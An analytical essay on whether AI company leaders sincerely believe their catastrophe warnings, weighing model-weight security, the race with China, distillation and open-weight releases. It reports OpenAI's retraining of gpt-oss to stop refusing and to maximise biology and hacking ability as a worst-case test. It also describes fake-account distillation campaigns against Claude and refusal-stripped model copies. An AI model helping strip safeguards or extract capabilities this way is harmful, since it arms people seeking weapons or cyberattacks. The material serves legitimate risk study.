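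Mitch and colleagues conclude that strict government standards may be justified if decision-makers think AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm. A company leader who says it could would be expected to favor relatively strict standards. They could still object to a badly designed law, but a general preference for voluntary measures fits poorly with that view.

### Failures that inability can't explain

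No company could achieve SL5 when RAND studied the question, so not having it then was no evidence about whether a company's leaders believed the warnings. That reasoning doesn't apply to measures that are cheap and available, such as reducing the number of people who can copy the weights. Suppose that 30% of leaders who believe the warnings would neglect such measures, perhaps through bad management, and that 80% of leaders who don't believe them would. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader believes the warnings, and then finds neglect, should lower that estimate to about 27% (30/110).

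The 80% figure may be too high, because developers who don't believe their models are dangerous still have trade secrets, which cheap security also protects. If only half of these developers would neglect it, the estimated probability that a negligent leader is one of them falls to about 38%. That weakens the case against such a leader, but it is still stronger than any case an observer could make from a failure to reach SL5.

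Companies can also prepare buildings and hardware, ask openly for government help or regulation, and delay a model until they can guard it. The table gives invented but plausible figures for how many leaders of each kind would take each step, and shows what an observer who starts at 50% should conclude from seeing that step.

| Step | Believers who take it | Disbelievers who take it | Estimate if the company takes it | Estimate if it doesn't |
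|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a model until its weights are safe | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| Preparing buildings and hardware years ahead | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| Adopting the cheap measures | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |
| Asking for help and for binding rules | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Reaching SL5 when nobody can | 0% | 0% | – | 50% |

Which step gives the best evidence of a company's beliefs depends on whether the company took it. Delaying a model because of weak security would be excellent evidence of belief, because the company would give up a lot and gain little. But failing to delay is almost no evidence of disbelief, since most believers would also carry on, for the competitive reasons already described. Neglecting the cheap measures would be the clearest sign of disbelief in the table, because even believers who worry about speed have little reason to neglect them.

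Whether a company prepares is good evidence of what it believes, but the main drawback is that outsiders rarely see the preparation. Requests for help are easier to see but require less of the company, which might welcome public money for its data centers, or rules that hurt smaller competitors, without fearing a catastrophe. A request is stronger evidence if granting it would hurt the company, for example by giving inspectors the power to stop a release.

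### Which steps the companies have taken

The industry knows about the cheap measures. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In June 2026, its director told a congressional subcommittee that many important controls for frontier AI are basic to all cybersecurity, such as access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

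Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted controls of this sort, but Faisal quotes Rosen as saying that neither is "fully" at SL3, which suggests that gaps remain. Because both companies have done part of the work, it would be unfair to lower anyone's estimate all the way to 27%. The most damaging discovery would be that a company had left one of RAND's urgent measures undone since 2024 when it could have finished it within a year.

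Anthropic can move fast on safety when it wants to. It set a January 2027 deadline for building an automated system that was better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them, and Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished early. In all 24 comparisons involving its biological weapons filters, the system matched or beat the best human attack, and it took one or two days where the human contests had taken weeks or months. Protecting weights involves more departments, suppliers and buildings, but the contrast shows how much a company can get done when the work is mostly within its control.

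Anthropic also has the best-documented record of long-term preparation. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), it had chosen two ambitious security research projects and begun work on them by April 2, 2026. But research costs much less than construction, and the company postponed the physical part of its isolated-network trial. Its preparation so far falls somewhere between a serious start and a way of keeping its options open. Less is public about its rivals' plans, which may be better or worse.

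Developers have a mixed record of asking for help. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. That could hurt Anthropic as well as its competitors, so it is better evidence than a request for subsidies. Meserole told Congress he would not advocate specific policies. He recommended strengthening existing channels for sharing information and asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export laws allow companies to share. These requests are sensible, but they match the option that RAND rated lowest for security. His silence on binding rules reveals little, because the Forum has a policy against lobbying.

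The Forum's spending is more informative. In nearly three years it has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, which is more than half a million dollars a year for each of its six members. The companies spend far more on their own security, and the Forum's money was never meant to pay for data centers. But if the competition argument is right, shared research is what developers should fund, because it lets all of them improve without any falling behind, and six of the world's richest companies could afford much more of it.

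Developers do seem willing to warn the government about dangerous discoveries. On December 6, 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption (reposted by interstice, 2026, as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). The administration asked the companies to pause the work. Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

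This is the closest thing in the public record to a test of whether developers will hold back work they can't protect. It is unclear from the story whether all of them paused. A company that did so gave up valuable research partly because it might not be able to keep it from a foreign government, which would be good evidence that it took theft seriously. A company that refused couldn't claim it was unable to pause, since stopping a line of research takes no special technology. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 are weaker evidence on this point because they weren't mainly about theft.

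### Building a model that nobody can guard

A leader who thinks a stolen model could cause a catastrophe, and who can't prevent the theft, should conclude that the company shouldn't build it. Inability doesn't excuse the company, because nobody forced it to create something it couldn't protect. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) similarly argues that the United States shouldn't let its developers push the frontier until they are secure against states.

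Companies usually reply that others will build the model anyway, and that a careful developer who drops out leaves the field to less careful ones. The four-developer example only partly supports this reply. If one of the four stops building such models, the chance that a thief gets at least one model falls from 76% to about 66%, which is a bigger reduction than if that developer stayed and cut its own risk to 10%. So if theft were the only concern, dropping out would be better. The case for staying has to rest on other benefits, such as safety research that rivals adopt, or influence over the laws that bind them.

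Those benefits may be real, but theft reduces them. If the worry is that careless people will get powerful models, a careful company that can't protect its weights may itself supply those models. Any developer can also give the same reply. Each can believe that it is more careful than the rest, though they can't all be right, and the argument would keep them all building.

A developer could take a middle course between dropping out and racing ahead. It could keep up with its rivals but wait until it can protect its weights before building a model much more dangerous than those a thief could get elsewhere. Theft would then add relatively little danger, and the company would keep most of its influence. Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly in the lead comes fairly close to this. But Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead, and the promise lapses once it no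 longer believes its lead is significant.

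## Whether the argument for racing China fits the state of security

Developers that keep building models they can't guard usually argue that someone worse, most often China, would build them otherwise. In January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail." He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He thought that if China couldn't get that many, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

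A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called it an "existential imperative" to stop the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead. By September 2026 he wanted the industry to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he still warned that not building the technology might leave it to authoritarian powers. He argued that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei's essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them.

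Sam Altman made a similar argument in The Washington Post in July 2024, three months after OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wrote that the United States was ahead of authoritarian governments but might not stay ahead, and that it needed, among other things, to protect model weights from hackers.

Both leaders have therefore publicly linked the race to security. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025 that the largest lead over China he could imagine was about two years, and that developers might spend six months of it making their models safe. He said that protecting the best models from theft by states for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from the US government and from AI models themselves.

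### A lead that can be copied

If China can copy the leading model, the United States gains very little by getting ahead. Aschenbrenner made this argument at length in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that, on the current course, China would get its best AI by stealing it from labs in San Francisco and London. He accepted that security slows research and that a company slowed by 10% may lose to its competitors. But he thought the United States would clearly be better off working at 90% speed and keeping its lead than working at full speed and having the whole lead stolen.

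That comparison overstates the benefit of security, because it assumes theft is certain without the slowdown and impossible with it. A more realistic example might start with a lead of 8 months over China, since in 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek's model close to American ones 7 to 10 months older. If there is a 30% chance of a theft that would cut that lead to 1 month, the expected lead is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1, or 5.9 months.

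Better security might cut the chance of theft to 10% but delay the developer by s months. The expected lead would then be 0.9 × (8 − s) + 0.1 × 1, or 7.3 − 0.9s months. That is more than 5.9 months if the delay is less than about 1.6 months.

The example assumes that each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, that a theft leaves a 1-month lead whether or not the developer slowed down, and that every month of lead is equally valuable. The longest delay worth accepting is (p0 − p1) × (L − l) / (1 − p1), where p0 and p1 are the chances of theft before and after the improvement, L is the lead without a theft, and l is the lead after one. The table varies the starting case, and all the figures are illustrative.

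| Case | Lead without theft | Lead after theft | Chance of theft | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 months | 1 month | 30%, cut to 10% | 1.6 months |
| Security works less well | 8 months | 1 month | 30%, cut to 20% | 0.9 months |
| Stolen weights are less useful | 8 months | 5 months | 30%, cut to 10% | 0.7 months |
| China has partly caught up by other means | 4 months | 1 month | 30%, cut to 10% | 0.7 months |
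| The two-year lead Amodei hoped for | 24 months | 1 month | 30%, cut to 10% | 5.1 months |

A bigger lead justifies more protection, so leaders who think they are far ahead of China have the strongest reason to secure the weights. Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown would lose about 1.2 months of progress over a year, which is justified in the starting case. Over two years it would lose 2.4 months, which is too much unless the longer period also gives spies more chances to steal the weights.

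The assumption that each month of lead is equally valuable is doubtful. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want a lead partly because it gives developers time to make AI safe. If that work takes 6 months, a 1-month lead is nearly useless for it. In the starting case, the developer has a 70% chance of getting its 6 months without better security and a 90% chance with it, provided the delay is no longer than 2 months. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that strict security might also slow the safety work. If the work took 7 months instead of 6, the longest acceptable delay would fall from 2 months to 1.

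A more basic objection is that nobody has established how much a lead matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models would lead to military domination, and why models should matter more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. If a lead of a few months matters little, theft does the country less harm, but there is also less reason to race.

The example also conflates a company's lead with a country's. If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI overtakes it, the American lead over China may not shrink, so fear of China alone can't explain why a company refuses to let an American rival pass it. Its leaders would also have to believe that the rival is more reckless or easier to steal from, or they may simply want to win.

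### Six weeks for security

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to pretraining, the long first stage of training. Amodei moved the start from November to January to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The delay is therefore better evidence of concern about theft than the reports that focused on hacking safeguards suggested.

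In the starting case, a six-week delay (about 1.4 months) would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of theft from 30% to about 13%. Six weeks of work probably can't reduce the chance of theft by a state that much, but security doesn't have to justify the whole delay, because Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that push the frontier to safety work.

The delay may have hurt the company less than it seems. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), and the announcement came as AI safety advocates were increasingly criticizing the company. Still, its leaders couldn't have been sure investors would approve. A leader who thought theft was unimportant could also have delayed the model over alignment concerns alone, without drawing attention to the company's security.

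### What stolen weights are worth without chips

Theft matters less to the race if stolen models quickly become outdated. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thief could train the equivalent of a $1 billion model for about $500 million six months later and $250 million after a year, so the amount saved by stealing the model halves every six months. He also told ChinaTalk that using a stolen model to develop the next one is much harder than running it, partly because the original developer optimized it for a different computing cluster.

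Aschenbrenner conceded part of this in 2024, when he wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it wouldn't do much for China. He worried most that China would steal a model able to automate AI research, just before AI began to improve itself rapidly. China could use such a model to build its successors, so it wouldn't matter that the stolen copy was soon out of date. By September 2026, Amodei had written that AI was starting to help build its next generation across the industry. If he is right, this defense of weak security is becoming less convincing.

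China's shortage of advanced chips is a better reason to think it would gain little from stolen weights. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips in early 2025, when Amodei thought the decisive models would take millions. In January 2026, Amodei still thought China was several years behind in mass-producing the best chips. If an American developer could run a million copies of a model on research, a thief with a tenth of the computing power could run only 100,000, and fewer if the research also needed chips for experiments.

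A shortage of chips offers no such protection against uses that need only a few copies of a model, such as planning a cyberattack or getting help with a weapon. Export controls may also give China more reason to steal weights if they block training but still allow chips that can run a finished model. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the H20, an Nvidia chip the United States still allowed China to buy, was good for running models but not for training them. A country with plenty of those chips would struggle to train a frontier model but could run a stolen one.

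China's chip shortage also may not last. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, far too late to matter for the race he expected. Aschenbrenner, however, thought China might build enormous data centers more easily than the United States, in which case equally good models might be enough for it to win. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Stan reports that Amodei's September essay asked for a crackdown on remote access to foreign data centers, presumably for this reason.

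A leader who agrees with Amodei about chips can sincerely put export controls ahead of weight security. But supporting export controls is weak evidence of sincerity, because chipmakers bear most of the cost, while a developer's own security costs it money and slows its work. Aschenbrenner made a similar complaint in *Lock Down the Labs*. He estimated that export controls cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars to make computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs, and that leaked algorithmic secrets were giving those labs an equal advantage back.

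### Losing the lead through the front door

Securing the weights might not preserve the lead, partly because of those secrets. Aschenbrenner thought they could help China as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in its computing power, and that they needed strong protection years before the weights did.

Distillation is another reason, and there is much more public evidence of it. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that it significantly reduced the time and money these companies needed to train a frontier model. The companies had extracted billions of tokens, often through proxy services called "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from. The agencies advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and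 subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. The error doesn't undermine the advisory's general finding, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) supports with the company's own records.

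Anthropic linked its largest case, more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba used the results to help train its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another. Anthropic also attributed over 23 million exchanges in the same three months to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek.

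Alibaba hadn't responded to a request for comment when the state-run Global Times covered an earlier version of the accusation in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). On September 9, China's commerce ministry called the American agencies' accusations groundless, described distillation as a common, neutral technique, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokesperson said she hadn't read the specific reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Global Times, 2026, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*).

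In defending distillation as normal, the ministry doesn't answer the claims about fake accounts and proxies. But its point about American companies has some merit, since both governments agree that distillation itself can be legitimate.

In the lead-time example, distillation has the same effect as China having already partly caught up. If distillation has cut the lead from 8 months to 4, securing the weights is worth a delay of only about 0.7 months. This reasoning doesn't apply to models that outsiders can't use, because a rival would have to steal them. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

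### Why companies object to distillation

A company might fight distillation because it fears catastrophe, wants the United States to stay ahead, or is losing money. Anthropic has reasons of all three kinds. It warns that its safeguards don't carry over to distilled models, and its researchers found that such models can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. In a letter about Alibaba that Reuters saw, Anthropic argued that distillation helps China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Its commercial complaint is that Moonshot, a competitor, secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its own model's work.

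A leader with any of these motives would complain, so the complaints are weak evidence of which motive matters most. Anthropic's choices about what to protect are better evidence. It gave its Fable model stronger safeguards around hacking. According to Anthropic, Zhipu (the Z.AI of the advisory) gave up trying to distill Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A company concerned only with revenue would have less reason to single out hacking, since ordinary coding is worth more to most customers.

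Amodei's comments to ChinaTalk also suggest that he is motivated by more than commercial rivalry. He said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods for making models safer. This is easy to say, but a leader who only wanted to keep a competitor behind would have no reason to offer it help.

Revenue still limits how far Anthropic goes to keep its models' abilities from China. A leading company with that as its overriding aim could sell only to customers who had proved their identity. Anthropic can require proof when it sees signs of abuse. That is a sensible compromise for a business, but people can still open new fake accounts.

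Companies also publish far more about distillation than about attempts to steal their weights. They can publish a count of suspicious requests without telling attackers much, so the difference doesn't show that they care less about theft.

But a company that calls distillation a threat to the American lead can't easily play down weight theft, because the original model is at least as good as an imitation. If China's shortage of chips makes stolen weights nearly harmless to that lead, it should do much the same for distilled models, which also need chips.

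### Beliefs that would reconcile racing with weak security

Leaders can sincerely want to beat China while running companies whose model weights a state could steal. They might believe that chips will decide the race, that China already gets most of what it needs through distillation and leaked secrets, or that the models worth stealing don't exist yet and good security will be in place before they do. Leaders who believe any of these would consider today's weights less important to keeping the lead.

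The belief about timing is the hardest for Anthropic to defend, because on its own schedule the decisive models could arrive months before the security needed to protect them. The belief about chips fits Amodei's record much better, since he has consistently called chips the most important bottleneck. But that belief applies only to the race with China. Someone who also fears that a stolen model could help terrorists build a weapon still has to protect the weights, because terrorists wouldn't need the chips to run a million copies.

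Speed is also a weaker excuse for weak security than it was. Amodei argues that American companies can slow down together for alignment without losing their lead. If so, they can also slow down together for security. A leader who accepts that, but would refuse to slow down for security even if every American rival did, can't blame China for the refusal. Leaders who would slow down only if their American rivals did may be sincere about China, but those rivals are holding them back.

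## Open-weight releases by developers that warn of catastrophe

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone what a spy would have to steal. It can't claim that it was unable to protect them, because keeping a file off the internet doesn't require a hardened data center. A state that steals weights may also keep them to itself, whereas anyone can download a published model, including the novices who feature in most warnings about biological weapons. If a developer's leader called a model catastrophic in the wrong hands and then published it, critics would have a strong argument that the leader didn't believe the warning.

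Developers whose leaders warn of catastrophe have published the weights of models that were old, small or both, but none is known to have published the weights of its best models.

### Which models they have published

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. It found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be roughly converted into months. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models it published on August 5, 2025, scores 140.8. OpenAI's o1 had already scored higher in December 2024, which puts gpt-oss-120b about eight months behind the frontier. The margin of error is wide, from slightly above the score of o3, OpenAI's leading model of April 2025, to slightly below that of o1-mini, from September 2024.

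For older models, the research firm SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks, counting the best result of each period as 100.

| Release | Weights published | Distance from the frontier | Has its leader warned of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 2 | July 2023 | 40 on the SemiAnalysis scale, against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 86 on the same scale | No |
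| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | About 8 months | Yes |
| xAI's Grok 2.5 | August 2025 | Probably 8 months or more | Yes |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | Perhaps up to a year | Yes |

xAI had published its first Grok model in March 2024. Grok 2.5 was its best model of that year, according to the news digest FeedBagel's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b*, but by the time xAI gave it away the company was already selling Grok 4. Google's Gemma models are small by design. Epoch gives no score for Gemma 4, but its collection Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

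Meta moved the other way, from open weights to a proprietary model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that Llama 4, Meta's 2025 model, fell short of expectations. On April 8, 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, its first proprietary model, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on Epoch's index, less than three points, or about two months, behind the best model then available. Meta therefore stopped giving away its best model at about the time that model became worth selling. Fear is a poor explanation for the change, because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was still arguing in July that it "seems dangerous" to think only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe. Publishing weights is weak evidence that a developer does not fear its models, and keeping them private is equally weak evidence that it does, unless something rules out the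 commercial motive.

Chinese developers have released the weights of models closer to the frontier. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, the model was about six points, or roughly five months, behind the best model then available. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average in the first months of 2026.

### Training gpt-oss to do harm

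OpenAI's release is the best documented. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that an attacker with the weights can retrain the model, so it isn't enough to judge its risk by how often it refuses dangerous requests, as developers had usually done. Before the release, these OpenAI researchers retrained the model to be as harmful as they could make it. They assumed an attacker who had expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

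They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to research questions on the web and gave it data that experts had helped prepare. It also had o3 insert mistakes into laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practice finding them. OpenAI then compared the retrained model with o3, which it had rated below High, the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how, but did worse than o3 on the other main tests and worse than human experts at debugging protocols. On a separate set of tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

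For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 practice challenges that involve breaking into a system to find a hidden string of text, but this barely helped. On professional-level challenges held back for the final test, the gain was within the margin of error and the model stayed below o3. In simulated networks, every model failed completely without hints. The failures were mostly due to general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That might suit someone searching public code for flaws, but not an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

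According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after this retraining. The company also decided that the release wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It didn't retrain the model to be better at improving AI systems, the third danger in its framework, because it thought gpt-oss was far below High in that area.

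OpenAI would have had little reason to do this work if it thought misuse was imaginary, and it delayed the release in July 2025 for extra safety tests. But it also judged its own model. It asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method, and it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent.

Wallace and colleagues admit that an attacker might do better with more training data, better tools, or the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The tests measured what OpenAI could get out of the model in the summer of 2025, but anyone who downloaded it can try again with newer training methods and tools.

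### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Much of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss rested on marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people could do with the release than without it. The company gave this comparison more weight than it had for earlier releases because it couldn't withdraw the model later. On general ability, the comparison favored release. Eleven days earlier, Alibaba had released an open-weight Qwen3 model that scores five points higher than gpt-oss on Epoch's index, so anyone who wanted a capable model that no developer monitored already had a better one.

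The biology results were less clear. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models OpenAI tested, but OpenAI hadn't retrained its rivals' models, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. On most of the tests, another open model scored at or near the level of the ordinary version of gpt-oss without web access.

Assessing marginal risk is problematic because the baseline changes as other developers release stronger models. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1. Partway through the work, Alibaba and Moonshot released stronger models, and OpenAI added them to the comparison and cited their capabilities as a reason its own release changed little. That was fair, since those models were available, but the next developer could cite gpt-oss in the same way.

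Suppose each new release raises the best public score by two points, which could be considered a marginal change. After seven releases, the best public score has risen 14 points, equal to a year of progress at the frontier, even though no single release was much more dangerous than what was already public. Similarly, if each release independently adds a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, 20 releases carry a combined chance of nearly 10%.

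Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, in case a series of small steps carries open models to High or Critical. The two standards may already conflict. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly above GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025. By the marginal standard, OpenAI could now argue for publishing a model as good as GPT-5. By the absolute standard it might have to refuse, because it had been treating one of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology since July 2025. (Epoch's index measures general ability, so Kimi K2.6 may be weaker in biology than its score suggests.)

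OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a stronger successor to gpt-oss. AI Central's 2026 survey still lists gpt-oss as OpenAI's open-weight offering, and OpenAI didn't describe as open-weight any of the models its *Research* page lists from late September to early November 2026. The lack of a successor would be consistent with the absolute standard, but equally consistent with OpenAI preferring to charge for good models.

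Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since the release. OpenAI expected this when it decided to release the model, so the modified versions don't show that the decision was wrong. They do mean that it depended entirely on the model being too weak to cause a disaster. Transformer's larger complaint is that developers make these decisions alone, without shared standards. A company that misjudges an open model can't withdraw it, whereas it could restrict a closed model the next day.

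### The July 2026 letter

When OpenAI published gpt-oss, Sam Altman said the aim was "to get AI into the hands of the most people possible" (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft's open letter of July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is the fullest recent version of that argument. At the time, the White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which many American companies use, including several of the letter's signatories.

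The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced AI cheaply, let customers keep control of their data, and stop a few companies from controlling a critical technology. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that more people will find and fix a model's flaws if more can examine it.

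OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed the letter when it first appeared (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed later, as did SpaceX, which now runs Elon Musk's AI business. Anthropic isn't on Microsoft's published list of signatories. By August 2 the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

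The letter's signatories argue that relying only on closed models isn't safe, partly because they "can be breached." A foreign intelligence service that steals a closed model may end up better equipped than a hospital's security team. That is a good reason to give defenders access to strong models, but a weaker reason to publish the weights, because a developer can give access only to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Publishing the weights would also give the model to criminals who couldn't have stolen it.

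The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, answered the letter in a newsletter, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. It argued that attackers usually gain more than defenders from the same technology. For example, AI might help develop a vaccine after someone released a deadly pathogen, but people would die waiting for it.

In October 2026 Epoch found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws, but users remain exposed until they receive the fixes. On Epoch's hacking index, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, around the time Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too good at cyberattack for general release. The government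 may soon make some of these release decisions itself. According to Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*, the White House reportedly plans to extend its AI framework to open-weight models once their hacking abilities match those of Mythos.

A signature on the letter is weak evidence of what a leader believes. The letter committed nobody to publishing anything, and the signatories wrote of reserving "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems." Many of them also build products on open models and would lose money if the government banned those models. A developer can also consistently defend publishing weak models while locking up strong ones. OpenAI signed the letter and a few weeks later announced in *Path to Astra* that its newest model was the first to reach Critical for hacking and needed stronger safeguards.

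### Today's model and tomorrow's

Publishing a model is strong evidence that the leader doesn't think that particular model could cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of leaders who thought a model catastrophically dangerous would publish it, and 40% of those who thought it safe would. An observer who initially sees a 50% chance that the leader considers the model that dangerous should lower the estimate to about 5% after the release.

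The 2% may be too low, because a leader could think a model dangerous and still publish it if they consider AI in the hands of a few companies or governments even more dangerous. If 10% of the worried leaders reasoned this way, the observer's estimate would fall only to 20%. This explanation isn't needed for gpt-oss, since OpenAI's own tests had put the model below High.

The same release is much weaker evidence of what a leader believes about future models. Someone who expects catastrophe from AI that can automate research has no reason to hold back a model that can't reliably debug a laboratory protocol. If 30% of leaders who fear later models would publish a safe model today, compared with 40% of those who don't, the observer's estimate that the leader fears later models should fall from 50% to about 43%. Critics who treat gpt-oss as proof that Altman's warnings are empty are confusing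 what he believes about that model with what he believes about later ones.

A promise to publish every successor, however capable, would be stronger evidence that a developer's leaders do not fear later models. Perhaps 3% of leaders who fear later models would make such a promise, compared with 20% of other leaders, in which case the estimated probability that the leaders fear later models would fall to about 13%. OpenAI has made no such promise. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability, and wrote that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for certain tasks.

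Open-weight releases also limit what critics can conclude from weak security. OpenAI's leaders plainly don't believe that a thief could cause a catastrophe with a model no more capable than gpt-oss, so poor protection for such a model isn't evidence that their warnings are insincere. Critics need to look at how a company guards the models it refuses to publish, especially those it has called too dangerous to release without safeguards.

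## Security ratings set beside leaders' stated probabilities

Some company leaders have stated the danger as a probability, often called p(doom), short for "probability of doom." A simple test of their sincerity is whether the leaders who give higher figures run companies that guard their model weights better. The test requires comparable figures from the leaders and comparable security ratings for their companies, and both are hard to get.

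### Where the figures come from

Dario Amodei gave his best-known estimate on September 17, 2025, when an interviewer at an Axios event in Washington asked for his p(doom), the chance that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well," according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Those figures leave no room for a middling outcome, so he was probably giving rough odds and not a careful forecast. His answer also covered more than p(doom), because things could go really badly without everyone dying. In July 2023 he had put the risk that AI "will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%," as Fortune (2023) reported.

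Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" at a summit in Saudi Arabia in 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Later accounts cite only the top of that range. Axios reported "as high as 20%" in 2025, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives "around 20%." Scribner also gives Amodei's estimate as 10–25%, which seems to combine his answers from 2023 and 2025.

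Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% "within the next decade." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes this but then describes it as a chance of destruction by 2030, about six years too early. Hubinger's figure doesn't contradict Amodei's, since extinction is only one way things could go really badly.

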